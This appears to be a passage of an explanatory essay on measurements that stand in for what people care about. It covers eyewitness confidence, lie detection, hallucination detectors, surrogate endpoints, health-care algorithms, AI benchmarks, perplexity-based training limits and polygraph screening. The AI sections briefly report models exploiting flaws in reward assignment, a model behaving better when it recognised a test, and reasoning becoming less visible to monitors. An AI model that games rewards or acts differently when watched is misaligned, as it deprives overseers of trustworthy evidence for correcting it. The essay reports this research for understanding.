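Mickes and colleagues therefore think that jurors should hear about initial confidence even when the police broke a rule. This seems right as long as jurors also learn how the line-up was run. More confident witnesses may still be more accurate than less confident ones even when the accuracy of those who say "I'm certain" has fallen from 97 percent to 66 percent. That may be enough for a detective deciding which of two leads to follow first, but a juror deciding whether to convict needs to know how likely the witness is to be wrong.

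The survey *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024) found that experts had become more favourable to a witness's initial confidence as a sign of accuracy. BBC Science Focus reports that 90 percent agreed that confidence can be informative if police follow best practice and ask immediately. The speed of an identification may also be informative. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) studied showups, in which police show a witness one person shortly after a crime. In a laboratory experiment with 229 people, identifications that were both fast and highly confident were more likely to be right.

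### Listeners and manner

Jurors usually see a witness only in court, after any feedback has already influenced the witness. Smalarz describes a 2014 experiment in which people watched videos of witnesses testifying about a simulated crime. When the witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70 percent of the accurate ones and 36 percent of the mistaken ones. When the witnesses had been told they were right, viewers believed about 63 percent of both groups. A later experiment by Smalarz did not find that feedback made viewers worse at telling the two groups apart, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

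People also use a speaker's manner to judge whether the speaker is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average, they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly judged 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths. In the terms used for the stress gauge, that is a hit rate of 47 percent and a false positive rate of 39 percent, which gives an AUC of 0.54. The gauge's AUC was higher, at 0.60, even in the harsher interview.

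People judged truthfulness better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed tended to look more deceptive, which is a serious problem for innocent suspects, who have such a reason.

One explanation for the low accuracy is that people judge *demeanour*, the general impression of honesty that someone gives. Some people seem honest even when they lie, and others seem shifty when they tell the truth. Timothy Levine and colleagues (2011), in *Sender Demeanor*, tested this by choosing which speakers people saw. In one condition, the truth-tellers seemed honest and the liars seemed dishonest. In the other, the liars seemed honest and the truth-tellers seemed dishonest. This choice explained up to 98 percent of the variation in accuracy, so the viewers were judging largely by demeanour. In an ordinary mixture of speakers,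 demeanour and honesty are only weakly related, so accuracy is close to chance.

Another explanation is that liars and truth-tellers don't behave very differently. Maria Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, found that people's intuitive judgements relied on roughly the right signs, but the signs were weak. Both explanations could be true, since viewers who find little evidence of lying may fall back on a general impression. Hartwig and Bond concluded that teaching people which signs to look for would help less than questioning speakers in ways that make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

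### Consistent answers from language models

A language model's uncertainty can serve as a proxy for error, even though the model has no demeanour. If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. A detector that measures this variation needs no examples labelled as lies, unlike the probes for lying.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed an influential version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest form it is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group and the sum is over all groups. It is zero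 if every answer has the same meaning.

Suppose someone asks three models for the capital of Australia ten times each:

| Answers | Semantic entropy | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 0 | Reliable, and it is right |
| 5 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 2 Melbourne | 1.03 | Not applicable, since the score is high |
| 10 Sydney | 0 | Reliable, but it is wrong |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones. A simpler measure that did not group answers by meaning scored 0.69. The models are now several generations old, but the method has a limit that does not depend on their age. It detects inconsistency, so it can miss a common misconception that a model has learned and repeats every time, and it would also miss a consistent lie. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect arbitrary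 errors, which they call "confabulations", and exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of its training.

The method's accuracy therefore depends on what kinds of error are common. Suppose a model gives 100 true and 100 false answers, and 90 of the true ones are consistent. If 20 of the false answers are also consistent, 18 percent of the answers that pass the test are false. On a subject full of popular myths, 70 of the false answers might be consistent, and then 44 percent of the answers that pass would be false. As with the stress gauge, taking more readings would not help.

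A model can even be consistently wrong on a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Adi Simhi and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model could consistently answer correctly and made seemingly trivial changes to the prompt. Across several models and sets of questions, some of the changes led to wrong answers given with high certainty, including by the measure of semantic entropy. Existing methods for reducing errors worked less well on these confident mistakes than on others. A probe trained for the purpose did better, so the model's activations may contain some evidence of the error that measures of certainty don't detect.

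### Readers and judges who prefer confidence

The wording of an answer can also mislead readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

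Developers often use one language model to grade another. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how these judges responded to phrases that express certainty or doubt. All the judges, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers that contained such phrases, and they penalized doubt more than certainty. A correct answer could therefore lose marks for admitting uncertainty.

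This matters more when the marks are used in training. Many developers train models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Jixuan Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tended to favour answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Training on such scores can make a model express more confidence without making it more accurate, just as praise can for a witness.

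Steyvers and colleagues tried to fix this problem by rewording explanations to match the model's internal confidence, for example by expressing doubt when that confidence was low. Readers then estimated more accurately how likely answers were to be correct, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But rewording doesn't help when the internal confidence is misplaced. If a model has high internal confidence that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the reworded explanation will sound confident too.

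## Substitute outcomes in medicine, health care and AI benchmarks

When the outcome people care about takes years to appear or is hard to record, they often measure a substitute, but the substitute can be misleading. A drug may improve a patient's test results without helping the patient live longer. A hospital's spending on a patient may not reflect how ill the patient was. A language model that can't do the maths may pass a maths test because it has seen the answers.

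### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised the death rate

In medicine, a *surrogate outcome* is a measurement that stands in for the outcome of a treatment. In the 1980s, cardiologists used the number of extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers as a surrogate for the risk of sudden death. People who had many of these beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats. Many doctors therefore prescribed the drugs in the hope of preventing deaths.

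The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths after a heart attack. The investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who averaged at least six extra beats an hour, and first checked whether a drug could reduce the extra beats by at least 80 percent. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because every participant had already shown the reduction in extra beats that doctors wanted.

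The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, earlier than planned. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
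| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the additional deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The usual explanation is that these drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart. This suppresses isolated extra beats, but it can also allow a signal to circle through damaged muscle and start a fatal rhythm. In a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not take it.

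The correlation that had misled doctors was real. *Association Between Ease of Suppression of Ventricular Arrhythmia and Survival* (Goldstein et al., 1995) reports, from the trial's data, that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of a rhythm problem than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. The patients who responded to the drugs probably had healthier hearts to begin with, but a doctor in ordinary practice might have credited the drugs for their better survival. Detecting the drugs' harm required a comparison with the placebo group.

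### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

The statistician Ross Prentice worked out what a surrogate would need to do in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, which appeared in 1989, the year the heart trial stopped. He wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He gave four conditions for checking this:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
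2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are associated.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*), where *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment.

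Two hypothetical drugs each suppress extra heartbeats in 900 of 1,000 patients, compared with 300 of 1,000 on a placebo. The first drug affects survival only by suppressing the extra beats. The second also raises every patient's risk of death by six percentage points through a separate mechanism.

| | Placebo | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with beats suppressed, of 1,000 | 300 | 900 | 900 |
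| Risk of death if suppressed | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Risk of death if not suppressed | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Deaths | 82 | 46 | 106 |

In every column, patients whose beats are suppressed are less likely to die than the others. Both drugs suppress the beats equally well, but the first prevents 36 deaths and the second causes 24. A trial that recorded only heartbeats would show no difference between the drugs.

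Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, used the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, distinguished three ways this can happen.

The treatment may do harm by a separate route, like the second drug in the table. Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, may be a real example. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reports that it raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 25 percent. But in the trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 of those who did not. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol measurements would not reveal.

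The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. If healthy hearts have few extra beats and also keep people alive longer, patients with few extra beats will live longer even when using a drug to suppress the beats is slightly harmful.

In the remaining case, the treatment changes the surrogate in the wrong patients. Suppose that improving a surrogate would kill 1 in 100 patients with mild disease and save 10 in 100 with severe disease. Among 8,000 patients with mild disease and 2,000 with severe disease, improving it in everyone would cause 80 deaths and prevent 200. A drug that improved it only in the patients with mild disease would cause 80 deaths and prevent none.

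All three cases are versions of the problem with chained correlations. A drug that improves a surrogate measure may not help the patient, even if patients who score better on that measure usually do better.

Prentice's conditions are hard to use. Checking the fourth requires a trial that records deaths, which is what the surrogate was supposed to replace. The trial also has to be large, because failing to find a difference between treatments is weak evidence that there is none. And a surrogate that meets the conditions for one drug may fail for the next, because that drug might have a side effect of its own.

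### Surrogates that have held up

A better way to check a surrogate is to compare its results with the real outcome across many trials. Sargent and colleagues (2005) did this for colon cancer in *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival As a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies*, which pooled 18 trials of drug treatment after surgery, with 20,898 patients. They tested whether the share of patients alive and free of cancer after three years could replace the share alive after five years.

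Treatment effects on the two measures had a correlation of 0.92, and the measures led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons. This is much stronger evidence than cardiologists had for relying on extra heartbeats. They knew that *patients* with fewer extra beats tended to live longer, whereas Sargent and colleagues showed that *treatments* that did more to prevent relapse also did more to prevent death. The link is also easy to explain, because colon cancer usually kills people after it returns. It could still weaken if patients began to live much longer after a relapse.

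Blood pressure has proved a good substitute outcome for drugs that work in quite different ways. Ettehad and colleagues (2016), in *Blood Pressure Lowering for Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Death*, combined 123 trials with 613,815 participants. Each reduction of 10 mmHg in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) lowered the risk of stroke by about 27 percent and the risk of death by about 13 percent. So many different drugs are unlikely to have all prevented strokes by some means other than lowering blood pressure. But beta blockers prevented fewer strokes than the other classes of drugs, so a doctor choosing between drugs needs to know more than how far each one lowers blood pressure.

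### Spending as a label for need

The heart drugs changed the surrogate without producing the expected benefit. A substitute can also mislead when nobody intervenes, if the data record something other than what the user wants to know.

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as more time with nurses. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the next year, and the hospital used this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

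Sick people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. One likely reason is poorer access to care, since patients who can't get to a doctor cost little, however ill they are.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so anyone who checked it only against costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked it against medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

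To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with the sickest Black patients below it until patients at the cutoff were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the label, the quantity the algorithm learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring patients when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

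The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The bias came from the choice to predict spending, so more data or a more powerful algorithm would not have corrected it. Even a perfect forecast of spending would, on average, have ranked a Black patient below an equally ill white patient. The researchers could find the bias only because they had other information about patients' health.

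The new label, a count of diagnosed illnesses, is still a substitute for need. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the records, so people who rarely see a doctor may appear healthier than they are. The count also gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight. A person's need for a programme depends on how much it would help them, which neither costs nor diagnoses measure directly.

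### Passing a benchmark without the ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks are named for a broad ability, such as reasoning, but the score is only the share of that benchmark's questions that a model answered correctly.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether the scores support the claims people base on them. They used the idea of construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl had developed for psychological tests. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something that has no agreed definition. Only about half came with any argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers often could not tell whether one model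 was better than another or the difference was due to chance.

One example of an AI benchmark uses maths problems from a competition that does not allow calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve problems of this kind, but not that it can solve them with awkward numbers. A score can also understate ability, as when a model solves a logic puzzle but loses the mark for laying out its answer incorrectly.

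Memorisation is the clearest way to pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. Benchmark questions are often on the internet, and developers train models on internet text. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new questions to match those in a popular maths benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new questions, while the scores of the best models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old questions tended to lose more, which suggests that those models had partly memorised the questions. The old benchmark had therefore exaggerated the ability of some models but not others, and nobody could have told from the original scores which ones.

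Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability being tested, remove unrelated demands from the tasks, check for memorisation and study models' mistakes. Most of this is ordinary practice in psychological testing. It is harder with AI models because a benchmark may go out of date within months, long before anyone has built up evidence like Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws.

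A model may also have an ability but not use it reliably. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to get a question right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 86 percent.

Two models can get the same score on a single try but differ in how consistently they answer each question. One model might always answer the same 97 of 100 questions correctly and always get the other three wrong. Another might have a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each try. Both would score about 97 percent on a single try. If a question counted only when the model answered it correctly on all five of five tries, the first would still score 97 percent, but the second would score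 about 86 percent (0.97 to the fifth power).

Which score matters depends on how the model is used. An occasional success is enough for someone who wants a mathematical proof, because they can let the model try many times and keep a proof that works, but someone who lets a model pay bills needs it to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

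The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already answered incorrectly, so the 86 percent does not measure how dependable these models are in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. The errors therefore seem to reflect a specific weakness as well as random slips.

### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

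Models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks, so some developers want a measure that doesn't consist of exam questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

At each point in the text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

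perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity would be 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and a lower loss is better.

Predicting text can require more than grammar. To predict the last line of a textbook calculation, a model has to reproduce a memorized answer or calculate it. Pachocki therefore sees training better predictors as the main source of AI's intelligence, and most other techniques as ways of using it.

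He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not train models past a limit until they had made enough progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

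The case for perplexity is that a single number reflects a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. It also reaches its limit more slowly than exam scores do. Developers can measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They therefore get a warning before the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

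A model's loss is also a better measure of how advanced it is than the number of calculations used to train it, because only the loss reflects improvements in algorithms. Laws in California and New York identify the most advanced models partly by whether training them took more than 10²⁶ calculations. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, explains that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, including some that were the most capable at the time. Better algorithms had reduced the computing needed.

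### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. To show this, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives these figures from the comparison:

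| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

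Reinforcement learning changes a model's capability without changing the surrogate, loss, whereas the heart drugs changed the surrogate without the hoped-for effect on the outcome. Both surrogates fail Prentice's fourth condition. Loss fails it because models with the same loss differ in capability depending on how the developer trained them afterwards.

Loss and the index have moved together more closely in Anthropic's recent models. From Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.248 to 0.243 to 0.237, and the index rose from 174.6 to 177.4 to 179.4. An unreleased model from November continued the trend, with a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. But an unreleased model from August had both a lower loss (0.238) and a lower score (175.8) than Opus 5.5. Loss is evidently informative about models from one company in one period, much as the stress gauge was under one interviewer.

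In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models that reason before answering, the capability index at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would apply to those models, especially since companies facing a limit would have more reason to work on other methods.

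A change in loss is also hard to translate into a change in ability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much. A given drop in loss may now add less ability, or the index may miss some of the new ability. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of text.

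### The dispute over a limit

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without giving up much. For example, it could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model on an objective other than predicting the next token. The finished product might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't buy a model for its loss. To lower a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport what the product can do.

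*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter "Z" could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a "Z", because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but in other cases it may be unclear whether a company is gaming the measure or has found a better way to train models.

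Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may learn to exploit mistakes in how the developer assigned them. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a flaw in even one could teach a model bad habits. Anthropic compared four models that went through reinforcement learning at about the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better, were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the weakest pretrained model to the strongest.

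Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. The model with the best score was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would.

Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it worries that a monitor may then see less of how they reached an answer. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

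The two companies disagree less than it seems from their arguments. Pachocki had himself named advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as problems, and he proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

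The capability index isn't enough on its own, because it is built from benchmarks and has their weaknesses. If models learn to pass the benchmarks without the abilities being tested, the index will still rise. Companies also can't calculate it until after reinforcement learning, when the model they might have wanted to avoid already exists. They can measure loss earlier, but it doesn't reflect whatever the later training adds. The two measures fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

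Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its faults. They argue that an incomplete limit would still slow progress, and that companies could amend the rule when someone found a way around it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on perplexity alone would come too late.

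Even a perfect measure of capability would not directly measure what the limits are meant to address. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's finding about unwritten reasoning links loss to people's ability to monitor models, but does not show at what loss monitoring would fail.

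## Acting on the result of an imperfect test

Like a limit on AI training, any test whose result leads someone to act needs a threshold. Choosing the threshold means choosing which mistakes to risk. The National Research Council showed how bad the options can be when the target property is rare, using the US Department of Energy's polygraph screening of laboratory employees as its example. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than the research gives reason to expect from a polygraph.

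| | Strict cutoff | Lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Correct verdicts | 84.0% | 99.5% |

With the strict cutoff, most of the spies fail the test, but the agency has to find them among the 1,606 people who failed. With the lenient cutoff, it has only 41 people to investigate, but 8 spies pass. The lenient cutoff gives the correct verdict 99.5 percent of the time, which is less than the 99.9 percent the agency would achieve by passing everyone without a test.

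Passing the test is weak evidence of innocence. A pass at the lenient cutoff lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported that very few of the people they screened failed. The National Research Council replied that a screening programme can fail so few people only by missing most of those who lie.

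### Rare properties and repeated errors

Much of the trouble in this example comes from the low base rate. If a test has a hit rate of *h* and a false positive rate of *f*, then failing it multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by *h*/*f*. At the strict cutoff, *h* is 80 percent and *f* is 16 percent, so a failure multiplies the odds by 5. Odds of 1 to 999 become 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. If the police gave the same test to 200 theft suspects, half of them guilty, the odds of guilt would start at 1 to 1 and a failure would raise them to 5 to 1, so 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty.

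A test that responded to lying itself and made only random errors would do no better with the same error rates. The false positive rate would have to drop from 16 percent to 0.08 percent for half of the people who failed the test to be spies.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen for a disease. According to the National Research Council, they only occasionally screen for very rare conditions. When they do, they either use a far more accurate test than the polygraph or follow up positive results with a better test, usually a more invasive or expensive one, and no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

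An agency could retest everyone who failed the polygraph, but how much this helps depends on why they failed. The table uses an assumed 80 percent chance that a spy fails each test.

| Tests failed in a row | Spies | Innocent people, if all errors are random | Innocent people, if 400 of them always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,598 | 1,598 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 256 | 550 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 41 | 419 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 7 | 402 |

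If chance alone decides which innocent people fail, four tests reduce the list to about 4 spies and 7 innocent people. But suppose 400 innocent people fail every time because the accusation frightens them, and the other 1,198 innocent people who fail the first test do so by chance. Repeating the test then clears nearly all of the 1,198 but none of the 400, so only about 1 in 100 people on the final list is a spy.

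These repeated failures are the part of the problem that comes from measuring a correlate, and they concentrate the harm on particular people. If an agency used the strict cutoff and tested everyone five times over a career, purely random errors would cause about 58 percent of innocent employees to fail at least once, but hardly anyone would fail all five tests. With purely persistent errors, 84 percent of innocent employees would never fail, and the other 16 percent would fail every time. Those 16 percent would look guiltier with each failure, although the later tests had added no information about whether they were lying.

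Failing once may make a second failure more likely. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others believe they are guilty. When someone is called back for a second test, both they and the examiner know that the first went badly.

Other kinds of evidence, such as a record of which files a person opened, can clear a frightened employee when another polygraph test can't. The Council advised that any agency that uses polygraph screening at all should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against the employee. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other methods, but found no serious studies of such combinations. It also found essentially no evidence that adding a polygraph result improves on what the other methods can predict.

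The error rates in the example are uncertain. All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, whereas examiners who screen employees ask about wrongdoing in general. If a harsher style of questioning doubled the false positive rate to 32 percent, nearly 3,200 innocent employees would fail at the strict cutoff. The agency might not notice, because the federal agencies that screened employees did not collect their data in a form that allowed checks of the test's accuracy.

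### Useful without being valid

A polygraph programme can produce benefits even if the polygraph can't detect lies. An employee may confess because they expect to be caught, and a would-be spy may never apply for the job. Such benefits are the test's *utility*. McCuin (2017), a retired army public affairs officer, made this argument for polygraph tests of National Security Council staff. A friend in the intelligence community had told him that the machine is often little more than a prop, because the threat of using it is enough to bring admissions.

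The National Research Council agreed that polygraph screening probably deters some violations and prompts some admissions. But these effects depend on what people believe about the test, so they are not evidence that it is valid.

Most of the evidence for these effects is anecdotal. The Council heard many accounts of people making admissions during polygraph examinations but found no direct scientific study of the test's utility. Indirect evidence suggests that a technique will have these effects if people think that it is likely to catch liars and that failing would have serious consequences for them.

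Researchers can isolate the effect of belief with a *bogus pipeline*, an inert machine that people take for a working lie detector. If the polygraph's sensors and scoring contributed to the admissions, people should confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with the inert machine. The Council knew of no evidence that they do. A long list of confessions therefore gives no reason to prefer the real instrument, although this does not prove that the two work equally well.

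Utility and validity can differ in size. Suppose 10 employees are considering espionage and fear of the polygraph deters 4 of them. The lenient cutoff would then catch about 1 of the remaining 6. The programme would have deterred or caught 5 of the 10, but an inert machine would have deterred the same 4 as long as people believed it worked.

Counting admissions can also mislead an agency about how well its programme works. The Council found that agencies sometimes judged the test by its ability to detect major security violations and sometimes by the admissions it produced, however minor. A programme could collect hundreds of confessions about mishandled documents and still miss every spy. Some of the confessions might also be false.

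A test's utility is hard to preserve when it depends on people believing the test works. The Council expected evidence against a technique's validity to undercut its utility in the long run. An agency that wants to keep the benefits therefore has a motive to exaggerate the test's accuracy to its employees. But security officials may have to take the test too, so it's difficult to persuade other employees without also persuading them.

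The Council worried most about overconfidence among these officials. If they trust the polygraph, they may relax other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigations, for people who have passed. In the example with the lenient cutoff, those people would include 8 of the 10 spies. Officials may also spend money on polygraph tests when it would do more good elsewhere, and lose skilled employees who have failed or are afraid of failing.

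Experts disagree about whether polygraph screening improves security overall. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Vance MacLaren, who wrote in the journal *Polygraph* that current screening procedures made a valuable contribution to national security. It also quotes a panel of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, who predicted in 1999 that polygraph testing by the Energy Department would probably make the country less secure. The deterrent effect and the harm from misplaced trust are both hard to measure, because an agency rarely learns about the spies it deterred or the ones it passed.

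### The Pentagon's search for leakers

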